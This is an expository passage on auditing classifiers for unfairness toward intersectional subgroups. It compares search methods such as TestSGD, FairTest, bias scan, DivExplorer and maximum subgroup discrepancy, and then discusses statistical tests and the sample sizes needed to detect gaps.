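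Kearns and colleagues proved that another version of the game gets close to the most accurate classifier within the limit in polynomial time, if both players can solve their prediction problems perfectly. In practice they can't, so both players used linear regression as an approximation in the experiments.

One experiment used records of 1,994 US communities to predict which 30% had the most violent crime. The Auditor could build subgroups from 18 attributes, mostly about race. Without a fairness limit, the classifier was wrong for 12% of communities and had a subgroup score of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a subgroup of 10%. Bringing the score below 0.005 raised the error to 16%, and removing the measured unfairness raised it to about 21%. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong for 30% of communities.

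Kearns and colleagues found that equalising rates on single attributes left considerably more subgroup unfairness than training with the game did on three of four data sets. On the fourth, a set of law school records, it did almost as well. The law school records had four protected attributes and the census records, where the difference was large, had three, so a small number of attributes doesn't explain the exception. The researchers measured everything on the training data, so the scores could be worse for new people.

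### Severe harm to small subgroups

Multiplying the gap by the subgroup's share of the population lets a classifier treat a small subgroup very badly. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and has an acceptance rate 50 percentage points below average scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A subgroup that makes up half the population gets the same score if its rate is one point below average. The scores match because each subgroup loses 5,000 acceptances per million applicants, even though those losses fall on 10,000 people in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

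Kearns and colleagues give a statistical reason for the weighting. In a sample of 1,000 people, a subgroup of 1% has ten members, and the acceptance rate of ten people can be far from the average by chance. An auditor therefore needs to be able to ignore very small subgroups and tolerate small gaps, and the single parameter γ allows both.

This justifies ignoring subgroups with few records, but a subgroup with a small share of the population can still have many. In a sample of ten million, a subgroup of 1% has 100,000 members, enough to estimate its acceptance rate to within about 0.3 points. Yet a 50-point gap in that subgroup would score only 0.005. The tester could lower the limit as the data grow, but a limit low enough to catch a 10-point gap in that subgroup would also fail a classifier for a gap of just over 0.2 points in half the population. Setting a minimum number of records and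 a maximum gap separately would avoid this problem. Němeček and colleagues, who use the weighted score, concede that neglecting subgroups with little data is a weakness, but argue that testing the remaining subgroups is still worthwhile.

### Black women in court

American courts had trouble with combinations of attributes and with small numbers long before anyone tested classifiers. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) examined lawsuits that black women brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination. She used the term intersectionality for the way race and sex combine in such cases.

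In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five black women challenged seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no black women before 1964, and every black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race discrimination case against the company. It refused to consider race and sex together, warning that protected classes could then multiply by "permutation and combination". The table of subgroups above shows that combining attributes does multiply the classes, but the ruling left black women protected only where their experience matched that of white women or black men.

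Other courts disagreed, and in 1980 a federal appeals court held that Title VII protects black women as a distinct group. White men's claims of reverse discrimination usually combine race and sex, but Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected one for that reason.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the plaintiff had statistics showing that the company promoted few women and few black workers. The court decided that she could not represent all women or all black employees, which left her with figures for black women alone. Those figures were so small that promoting just two more black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to what chance predicted, so the court was unwilling to infer discrimination. A fairness test that weights disparities by population share can similarly overlook a disparity affecting a small group.

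Testing combinations of attributes addresses only part of Crenshaw's criticism. She argued that the experience of black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, and that adding black women to an existing framework would not be enough.

### Gender Shades and later tests of face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of combinations. In spring 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing collections of photographs were poorly suited to this. One US government set of 500 people, for example, included only about 22 women with darker skin (4.4%). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale. The three lightest types counted as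 lighter and the other three as darker.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

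IBM's 20.3% for women is an average of 34.7% for darker women and 7.1% for lighter ones, so it describes neither. (The Face++ averages only work out if its error rate for lighter women was between 9% and 10%, so the published 6.0% is probably a mistake.)

Skin type and sex together raised the error rate of Microsoft's classifier by more than the sum of their separate effects. The rate was 0% for lighter-skinned men, 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. Adding the two increases would predict a rate of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%.

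Photographs from the African parliaments were often of lower quality, which could have explained some of the difference. South Africa's were consistent and included people of many skin types, so Buolamwini and Gebru examined them separately. There, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

All three companies soon released new versions, and by August 2018 the gap between the best and worst of the four subgroups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon, which the original test had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker women. The timing suggests that publicity helped but doesn't prove it.

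Later tests have found gaps that a test limited to sex and skin type would not measure. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports that Amazon's program and two others, InsightFace and DeepFace, made more errors on women whom the researchers had categorised as unattractive than on those categorised as attractive.

Some official tests now routinely report results for combinations of attributes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates software that estimates age from a photograph, which shops and websites can use to enforce age limits. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* says the results cover men and women from six regions of birth. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest programs.

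## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Buolamwini and Gebru knew in advance which four subgroups they wanted to compare. A bank that records its applicants' sex, race and age may not know whether to worry about young Asian women or black men over 60, so it needs a program that goes through the combinations and ranks them. TestSGD, which Zhang and Wang introduced in 2022, does this with a method simple enough to follow by hand.

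### TestSGD step by step

TestSGD first forms rules about one protected attribute at a time. A rule about race covers one or more races but not all of them, such as "Asian or black", so five races give 2⁵ − 2 = 30 rules. For age, the tool divides the range into ten equal bands. A rule covers any run of neighbouring bands short of the full range, such as 40 to 59, which gives 54 rules. Sex adds two more rules.

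The tool then combines the rules, using either one or none for each attribute, which gives 3 × 31 × 55 − 1 = 5,114 combinations in this example. Many of them describe very few people, and TestSGD drops any that cover less than 5% of the training records. For a model trained on US census data, it tested 880 combinations.

For each combination, TestSGD generates at least 1,000 inputs from inside the group and at least 1,000 from outside it. To generate an input representing a white man aged 40 to 59, for example, it picks such a man from the training data, chooses one of his unprotected features at random, and moves it up or down by one small step. It then runs the classifier on all the inputs. The group's score is the absolute difference between the rates of favourable predictions inside and outside the group, and TestSGD ranks the groups by this score.

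Zhang and Wang work through the example of white men aged 40 to 59, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted a high income for 283 of 1,000 inputs inside the group and 91 of 1,000 outside it, so the score is 28.3% − 9.1%, or 19.2 percentage points. The two margins of error are

1.96 × √(0.283 × 0.717 / 1000) = 2.8 points

1.96 × √(0.091 × 0.909 / 1000) = 1.8 points

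TestSGD adds the two margins to get 4.6 points, which is below its limit of five, so it stops sampling. Each margin holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, confidence.

That is more cautious than necessary, because the two estimates are rarely both off by their full margins in opposite directions. The usual formula for a difference between two samples gives a margin of 3.3 points at 95% confidence, and about 99% confidence for the margin of 4.6 points. The test also needs few samples, since 1,537 inputs of each kind would be enough even if both rates were 50%, which gives the widest margins.

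### What TestSGD found in 2022

Zhang and Wang tried the tool on eight neural networks. Their journal version followed in 2023. The models were small and the results are old, but they illustrate what such a search finds. The table shows the top-ranked group for each of the six models that classify records.

| Prediction | Top-ranked group | Rate inside | Rate outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
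| High income | Men aged 40–79, white or Asian-Pacific | 29.9% | 9.7% | 20.2 |
| Will open a deposit account | Clients aged 10–89 | 3.3% | 41.5% | 38.2 |
| Good credit | Women aged 60–69 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 21.9 |
| High risk of reoffending | Men of 40 or over, Hispanic or "other race" | 20.7% | 83.1% | 62.4 |
| Will pass the bar exam | Men, Asian or black | 84.5% | 99.5% | 15.0 |
| High violent crime | Communities at most 80% white where at least 40% of women are divorced | 83.8% | 23.2% | 60.7 |

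The fourth model was trained on records from COMPAS, commercial software that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. The other two models take text as input, and their top scores were only 6.5 and 6.6 points. Five of the six searches in the table took less than 16 minutes. The sixth, on communities, took eight hours because it had ten protected features, all continuous, and 13,282 combinations to test.

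### Problems with the ranking

The score has no sign, so a favoured group can top the list. In the census results, the three highest-ranked groups all consist of middle-aged and older men for whom the model predicts high incomes unusually often. A tester looking for the worst-treated people has to compare both rates to see which side the model treated worse.

This is hard to do for the COMPAS model. Zhang and Wang write that it rarely marks older Hispanic men as high-risk but marks 83.1% of everyone else that way. Figures in *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) imply that COMPAS itself marked 8.8% of the defendants who did not reoffend and 30.2% of those who did as high-risk, so at most 30.2% overall. A network that had learned to reproduce such scores should not mark 83% of people as high-risk. Zhang and Wang may have used a lower cutoff for "high". Or the labels may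 be reversed, in which case the top-ranked group is treated much worse than everyone else, rather than much better.

The direction also matters for the repair. Zhang and Wang retrained each model on extra examples from its top-ranked group with the opposite label. In the COMPAS model, the gap fell from 62.4 to 4.2 points and accuracy fell by half a point. The rate for the older Hispanic men rose from 20.7% to 80.9%, while the rate for everyone else hardly changed. If the label does mean high risk, the repair marked most of these men as likely to reoffend. Zhang and Wang rechecked only the group they had retrained on, so the gap for another group could have grown.

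Another problem is that the size limit applies to the group but not to the people outside it. The top result for the bank model compares clients aged 10 to 89, who must be nearly all of the bank's clients, with the few over 90. The 38.2-point gap reflects the model's odd treatment of the very old, although Zhang and Wang interpret it as discrimination against the young. Requiring at least 5% of the records on each side would remove such results.

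The bank result is also much less certain than its margin of error suggests. Suppose the bank has ten clients over 90 and the model predicts that four of them will open an account. TestSGD makes 1,000 near-copies of these ten people, finds a rate of about 40% and gives a margin of three points. A 95% interval for the rate among all people over 90, based on four out of ten, runs from 12% to 74%. TestSGD's margin covers only the error in estimating the rate among the people it generates, and making more copies adds no information about the population.

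Changing the size limit can change the verdict. For the law school model, the worst score was 16.3 points with a limit of 1%, 15.0 with 5%, and 1.0 with 10%, because the 10% limit excluded the groups of black and Asian men that had scored worst. For the COMPAS model, raising the limit from 5% to 10% lowered the worst score from 62.4 to 43.9. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably set the limit. Their formula applies it to the whole combination, but their discussion applies it to each rule, which would let much smaller groups through.

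### Comparing TestSGD with Themis and the Auditor

Zhang and Wang ran two older methods on the same models, Themis (Galhotra and colleagues) and the Auditor (Kearns and colleagues). Themis uses random inputs to compare the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model | TestSGD | Themis | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 20.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Deposit account | 38.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| COMPAS | 62.4 | 67.3 | 22.4 |
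| Bar exam | 15.0 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Violent crime | 60.7 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 38.8 |

Zhang and Wang count the higher scores as an advantage over the Auditor, but the two tools look for different things. The Auditor weights each gap by the group's share of the population. If w is that share, a the rate inside the group and b the rate outside it, then

weighted score = w × (1 − w) × |a − b|

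TestSGD ranks groups by |a − b| alone, so the Auditor can correctly pass over a small group that TestSGD ranks first. The 38.8 in the table must be an unweighted gap, because the weighted score can't exceed 0.25. The Auditor also defines its groups using weighted sums of all the protected attributes, which makes the groups hard to describe to anyone who has to act on the finding.

### Splitting the population

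Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) experimented with census data and counted about 84,000 combinations of up to five conditions with 15 features and over 200 million with 40, even after leaving out groups of fewer than 100 people. Their tool, also called FairTest, tests far fewer. The tester names a protected attribute, and the tool searches for the part of the population in which that attribute is most strongly associated with the output.

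FairTest begins with everybody and measures the association, for example as a difference in rates. It then tries splitting people by each of the other features, such as state or sex, and measures the association again within each part. It keeps the split with the highest average association, if that average is higher than before the split, and repeats the process inside each part. It stops when no split helps, when a group's definition reaches a set number of conditions (five by default), or when a group has fewer than 100 members.

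Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulation of an online shop that gave discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's stores. Overall, 6% of poorer customers and 6% of richer ones paid the higher price. Among white Californians, the rates were 8% for poorer customers and 4% for richer ones, and among black men in New York they were 4% and 1%. FairTest finds its groups in one part of the data and checks them in another, adjusting for the number of tests. Of 224 candidate groups, 100 passed this check. The tool reported only the 21 in which the effect was stronger than in any larger group containing them. The analysis covered nearly a million simulated customers and took a minute on an ordinary laptop.

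To see what FairTest misses, Tramèr and colleagues planted ten biased groups in similar data. The tool reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people, and gaps of about five points in larger groups. It reported no disparities that they hadn't planted.

A search that makes one split at a time can still fail completely. FairTest would expose the classifier that accepts only blue men and green women, because colour decides every outcome among men. Colour also decides the outcome for every young man under the classifier that accepts applicants described by an even number of the words "blue", "male" and "young". But no single split raises the association between colour and acceptance there, so FairTest stops at the start and reports nothing. Chance variation in real data might make the search continue, but a tester can't count on that.

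### Scanning for wrong predictions

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presents bias scan, a method that searches for groups whose actual outcomes differ from the classifier's predictions. It adapts the multi-dimensional subset scan (MDSS), a technique for detecting anomalies. Bias scan needs the classifier's predictions as probabilities. It also needs recorded outcomes, so biased records can distort its results.

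The scan measures how much better the predictions for a group would fit the outcomes if it multiplied the odds for everyone in the group by the same factor q. For defendants with predicted probabilities pᵢ of reoffending, the score of group S is the largest value over all q of

log q × (number in S who reoffended) − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the members of S. In the COMPAS data, a model built on the COMPAS scores and prior offences predicted that 50% of the 1,101 men under 25 would reoffend, and 60% did. The odds should have been 1.5 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the best q is 1.5. If every prediction had been exactly 50%, the score would be about 22. The predictions actually varied from man to man, and Zhang and Neill report a score of 24.5.

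Like TestSGD, the scan allows a group to include several values of an attribute, so four attributes with five values each give 31⁴ groups, or about 920,000. The scan saves time by changing one attribute at a time while keeping the rest fixed. For any given q, each value of that attribute adds its own amount to the score. The values can therefore be ordered so that the best set always consists of the first one or more, and five values require five checks instead of 31. The scan goes through the attributes in random order and repeats until the score stops rising.

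A search that changes one attribute at a time may get stuck on a group when no single change leads to a worse-treated one, even if a much worse-treated group exists elsewhere. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes the usual precaution, which is to start from the whole population, repeat the search from randomly chosen groups, and keep the worst-treated group found. This makes the search less likely to miss the worst-treated group but doesn't guarantee finding it.

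Zhang and Neill found no significant bias by race in the COMPAS predictions. This is compatible with the finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones, because a score can be equally reliable for both groups and still produce more false alarms in the group with the higher recorded rate of reoffending. They also found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose predicted rate of reoffending was 38% and whose actual rate was 21%. The group included only women with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason why scores of 4 and 5 should be different, and the scan could pick any set of values, so it probably fit some noise.

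That freedom helps when bias is spread thinly over related groups. Zhang and Neill planted bias in 100 artificial records and compared the scan with a regression method that considers each combination of attributes separately. When they spread the bias over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%. The regression did better when all the bias was in one combination.

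### Counting every large subgroup

Both FairTest and bias scan can stop searching too early, because a group's gap shows little about the gaps in its subgroups. Size is more predictable, since a subgroup can't be larger than the group that contains it. If women over 45 make up 3% of the defendants, black women over 45 can't make up more than 3%. A program that only tests groups containing at least 5% of the defendants can therefore count the women over 45 and skip all their subgroups. Database researchers have used this principle for decades to find items that shoppers often buy together.

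Pastor and colleagues use the same principle in a tool called DivExplorer. It examines every subgroup above the size limit, and they prove that it leaves none out. The score is the subgroup's rate minus the rate for the whole data set, so a plus or minus sign shows the direction. The rate can be anything the tester wants to compare, such as accuracy or the share of false alarms. In the COMPAS data, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as high-risk changes like this as the group gets narrower:

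| Group | Wrongly marked high-risk | Difference from all defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 8.8% | 0 |
| African-American men | 15.0% | +6.2 |
| African-American men with no prior offences | 9.7% | +0.9 |
| African-American men with more than three prior offences | 26.7% | +17.9 |
| The same, aged 25–45 | 30.8% | +22.0 |

DivExplorer shows which condition matters most by using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each condition's effect over all possible orders of adding the conditions. For the classifier that rejects all blue women, neither being blue nor being a woman makes a difference alone, but together they lower the acceptance rate by 50 points, so each accounts for 25 points of the drop. In the last group in the table, the number of prior offences contributes most, followed by race, while sex contributes little.

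An exhaustive search can find combinations of attributes that a search misses if it stops early. Pastor and colleagues created artificial data in which a classifier made errors only when three attributes had the same value, either all 0 or all 1. DivExplorer ranked those two groups first. Slice Finder, an earlier tool, stops subdividing a group once its performance is bad enough to pass a threshold. It returned six groups, each defined by only two of the three attributes, and found the correct two only after the researchers raised the threshold.

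DivExplorer took less than 20 seconds on five of six data sets, even with a minimum subgroup size of 1% of the records. It took up to 150 seconds on the German credit data because they have 21 attributes and, with only 1,000 records, a 1% minimum allows groups of ten people. The length of the output is a bigger practical problem. In the census data, a 5% minimum gave 4,534 subgroups, most of them overlapping. Pastor and colleagues reduced these to 40 by removing any subgroup whose gap changed by no more than five points when they dropped one of its conditions.

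The tool allows only one value per attribute, so it can't find "Hispanic or other race" as a single group. The tester must also divide ages and incomes into bands. Narrower bands never reduce the largest gap, but they may split the affected people into groups below the size limit. For data with many features, *Divisi* (2025) offers an approximate search instead, with a visual map of how the subgroups overlap.

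### Finding the worst subgroup by optimisation

A dataset can also have too few people to measure every subgroup by counting. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, found that 14 protected attributes from US census surveys define 5.77 billion subgroups. Their data on Hawaii and Maine covered 13,837 people, so there were more than 400,000 subgroups for every person.

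Their measure, the Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), compares how common a subgroup is in two populations. When a tester applies it to a classifier, these are the people it approved and the people it refused:

MSD = the largest value, over all subgroups S, of |P(S | approved) − P(S | refused)|

The classifier that accepts only blue men and green women has a discrepancy of 50 percentage points for blue women, who make up none of the accepted applicants and half of the rejected ones.

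To find the largest value without listing the subgroups, Němeček and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer programme, a set of inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknown uⱼ is 1 if condition j, such as "woman", is part of the subgroup's definition and 0 if it isn't. The unknown mᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the subgroup. For every condition j that person i does not meet,

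mᵢ ≤ 1 − uⱼ

so putting "woman" into the definition forces every man out. A second inequality keeps everyone who meets all the chosen conditions:

mᵢ ≥ 1 − (the sum of uⱼ over the conditions that person i does not meet)

A third constraint requires the subgroup to have at least ten members. Within these constraints, a standard solver maximises the difference between the subgroup's shares of the two populations. It divides the possible subgroup definitions into families and calculates an upper limit on the difference in each. It can then discard any family whose limit is below the largest difference found so far. When the solver finishes, no other subgroup in the data that meets the constraints can have a larger difference than the one it found.

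Němeček and colleagues ran the solver 250 times, covering ten data sets at five sample sizes with five repetitions of each, and limited each run to ten minutes. All but 13 runs finished. The experiments compared, for example, high earners with low earners or one state with another, but did not examine the decisions of a trained classifier. The theory of Kearns and colleagues still applies, so any solver will fail on some data sets.

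The method also comes with a bound on sampling error. With d yes-or-no attributes and at least N people in each population, the true MSD is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than the measured one plus

4 × √((2d + log(2/δ)) / 2N)

The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for most older measures of the distance between populations it grows exponentially. But the bound is loose in practice. For ten attributes, it allows an error of 14 points at 95% confidence with 10,000 approved people and 10,000 refused people, and 4.4 points with 100,000 of each.

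In 2026, Němeček and colleagues proved that MSD and the weighted score of Kearns and colleagues always put the same subgroup first. If the classifier approves a share p of all applicants, then

MSD = weighted score / (p × (1 − p))

and p is the same for every subgroup. MSD therefore also favours large groups over small ones. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.detect*, present a toolkit with an example in which a classifier refuses every young blue applicant, and the MSD is only 0.11. That is the subgroup's share of all refusals. A manager who read it as an 11-point gap in approval rates would badly underestimate the problem.

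The 2026 paper also tested the solver against the Auditor on census data, using the same kind of group the Auditor uses. The solver consistently found groups with notably higher weighted scores, so a classifier that passes the Auditor's check may still be over the limit. For this kind of group, however, the solver ran out of time before it could prove that it had found the worst one. It proved this only for subgroups defined by a plain list of conditions.

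### What each method guarantees and costs

Two complete searches of the same data can find different worst-treated subgroups if they measure "worst" differently. Suppose a lender approves 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, including 20% of a subgroup of 500 and 42.5% of a subgroup of 4,000.

| Measure | 500 people, 20% approved | 4,000 people, 42.5% approved |
|---|---|---|
| TestSGD: gap from everyone else | 31.6 points | 12.5 points |
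| DivExplorer: gap from the overall rate | −30 points | −7.5 points |
| Bias scan, with a prediction of 50% for everyone | 96 | 45 |
| Weighted score of Kearns and colleagues | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| MSD | 6 points | 12 points |

TestSGD, DivExplorer and bias scan rank the small subgroup first, while the weighted score and MSD rank the large one first. The bias scan score grows roughly with the number of people times the square of the gap, so it gives some weight to the subgroup's size but more to the gap. However strong its proof, MSD alone is not enough for someone who wants to protect small minorities.

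| Method | What the search guarantees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| TestSGD | Tests every combination that passes its size limit | 15 minutes for 1,590 combinations, 8 hours for 13,282 |
| FairTest | Nothing, since it may stop too early | 1 minute for a million people |
| Bias scan | A group that no change to one attribute would improve | Time that grows linearly, not exponentially |
| DivExplorer | Finds every subgroup above the size limit | Usually under 20 seconds |
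| MSD | Finds the largest discrepancy, if the solver finishes | Usually under 10 minutes, with up to 5.77 billion subgroups |

The times come from different computers and data, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For a lender with three or four protected attributes, counting every subgroup takes little computation, and DivExplorer's approach is the best place to start. The tester gets a complete list and can sort it by gap, size or a combination of the two. The solver is worthwhile when there are too many subgroups to list, but it returns only the worst one. To find the second-worst, the tester has to exclude that subgroup and run the solver again.

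## Deciding whether a gap in a small subgroup is real

A subgroup may rank last by chance. Suppose a lender's program favours no subgroup and approves 30% of applicants overall, and a tester compares 1,590 subgroups of 150 people each. If the subgroups don't overlap, the lowest approval rate among them will typically be about 18%, because some subgroups happen to contain more weak applications than others. The 12-point gap exists among those 150 people, but it would probably disappear in another sample from the same subgroup. For a tester, a gap is real if it would persist among other members of the subgroup.

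### The four-fifths rule

A fixed threshold doesn't account for chance. The four-fifths (80%) rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If a lender approves 50% of that group, any subgroup with an approval rate below 40% fails, whether it has 10 members or 10,000.

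| True approval rate in the subgroup | Chance of failing with 10 members | Chance of failing with 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 42% | 33% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 65% | Almost 100% |

When subgroups have 10 members, the rule fails about one in six of those the lender treats fairly and passes about a third of those whose true rate is only 30%. When they have 10,000 members, the rule avoids both errors, but it passes a subgroup with a rate of 42%. An eight-point gap in a group that large is almost certainly not due to chance, and it means 800 fewer loans.

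The guidelines make an exception for differences based on small numbers, but a tester who uses only the 80% figure leaves out the exception. Some papers also change the rule. For example, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a limit of 20 percentage points on the difference between rates, but the original rule uses their ratio.

The rule may soon lose its official standing. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the US government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations in July 2026, after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent its own proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for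 review. National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027, but the commission had not yet issued a final rule.

### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues replace the threshold with a statistical test of whether the true gap could be zero. For large groups, they calculate a 95% confidence interval:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

Suppose a lender approves 24% of a subgroup and 30% of 9,600 other applicants. If the subgroup has 400 members, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates runs from −10.3 to −1.7 percentage points. This interval excludes zero, so the gap counts as a violation under the test. If the subgroup has 50 members, the interval runs from −17.9 to +5.9 points. It includes zero, and the same six-point gap could easily be chance.

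This formula fails when everyone in a small subgroup gets the same answer. If p is 0, p(1 − p)/n is also 0, so the formula treats the subgroup's rate as known exactly. One test set from the US census data contained only two girls under 18 of "other" race, and the model predicted a low income for both. The interval for their gap was −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is too narrow for a sample of two. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data, gave the same interval, because resampling two low predictions never produces a high one.

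For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, an assumption made beforehand about which rates are plausible. Their default prior amounts to adding one imaginary person to each of four categories: approved members, refused members, approved non-members and refused non-members. They then draw many sets of rates that fit the enlarged counts and calculate the gap for each set. The middle 95% of these gaps form an interval, which for the two girls runs from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

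| Subgroup in the census data | Members | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian-Pacific men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The test uses the large-sample interval if each of the four categories contains at least 30 people, and the Bayesian interval otherwise. The cut-off makes little difference. Over 20 random splits of the census data, the test reported 1,159 violations with a cut-off of 1, 1,098 with a cut-off of 10, and 1,097 with a cut-off of either 30 or 1,000. A tester could probably use the Bayesian interval throughout.

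Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a fixed limit of ten points. In the COMPAS data, one small subgroup's gap exceeded the limit in about half of the 20 splits, so the result depended on which records were in the test set. The new test found no significant gap in any split. In the census data, it flagged a gap of less than ten points in a large subgroup, which the fixed limit missed. Nobody knows the true gaps in these data, so the comparison shows that the new test is more consistent, but not how often it is right.

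### Groups too small to test

In some subgroups, no result could count as evidence of disadvantage. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls these subgroups the "no-power zone". Which subgroups fall in it depends on the classifier's overall refusal rate. If that rate is 30%, a subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 refusals to show disadvantage. At 40% it needs at least 8, and at 50% at least 9.

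If it refuses 90% of everyone, no subgroup of fewer than 35 people can show disadvantage, even if the classifier refuses all of them. With n refusals and no approvals, the upper end of the Bayesian interval for the subgroup's approval rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

This must be below 10%, the overall approval rate. It is just over 10% for 34 people and 9.7% for 35, so highly selective decisions, such as shortlisting for a popular job, are especially hard to test in small groups.

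The Bayesian intervals can produce too many false alarms in very small groups, although Ferrara and colleagues say they are calibrated for any sample size. If a classifier refuses 30% of people regardless of group, a subgroup of 10 has a 4.7% chance of 6 or more refusals and a 2.8% chance of none, which the test reports as an unfair advantage. Both results are false alarms, so the false alarm rate is about 7.5% instead of the intended 5%.

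### How many people a test needs

Before collecting data, a tester can calculate how large a subgroup has to be. Suppose the lender is known to approve 30% of applicants in general, and the tester wants to detect a subgroup rate of 20%. The test should have a 5% risk of a false alarm and a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of members needed is

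n = ((1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1)² ≈ 152

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.1 is the gap. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the population, finding about 150 members takes about 15,000 records. To detect a gap of five percentage points, the tester needs about 640 members, or 64,000 records.

Error-rate tests need even more people. A test for equal opportunity compares only the applicants who would repay, so if half the subgroup would repay, the tester needs 300 members to get 150 repayers.

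Because of these requirements, a list of significant gaps partly reflects which groups are large enough to test. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited models for 16 simulated medical prediction tasks using 15 patient attributes. The number of tasks in which an attribute showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with that size divided by the smallest gap the test could have detected.

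### The price of searching

These calculations are for a single subgroup that the tester chose in advance. TestSGD examined 1,590 combinations in one of its searches. Testing that many at the 5% level produces about 80 false alarms on average when no gap exists. TestSGD's margin of error applies to one combination at a time and isn't adjusted for this. Overlap between the subgroups doesn't change the average, but it makes the false alarms cluster, which may look like a pattern.

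The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 1,590 tests, each must meet a significance level of 0.003% to keep the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 4.16, and the number of subgroup members needed rises from about 150 to about 500. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the population, a sample needs about 50,000 records to include that many.

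Testing more subgroups only slightly increases the number of members each one needs. Correcting for a million subgroups instead of 1,590 raises that number to about 800, because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests. The error bound of Němeček and colleagues also relies on this logarithmic growth. The bigger obstacle is that the additional subgroups are usually smaller.

### Confirming a finding on fresh data

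A tester can avoid most of the correction by searching one sample and testing the worst-looking subgroup on another. That is a single planned test, so 150 members are enough again. The two samples of 15,000 records total 30,000 instead of 50,000.

The smaller sample is enough only if the search picked the right subgroup. A mistreated subgroup may rank below one that was merely unlucky, and the test on the fresh sample will then miss it. Testing the ten worst-looking subgroups makes this less likely, but correcting for ten tests raises the number of members needed in the fresh sample to about 260 per subgroup. The tester should also use the fresh sample to estimate the size of the gap, because the search tends to pick subgroups whose gaps are exaggerated by chance.

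### Accepting some false flags

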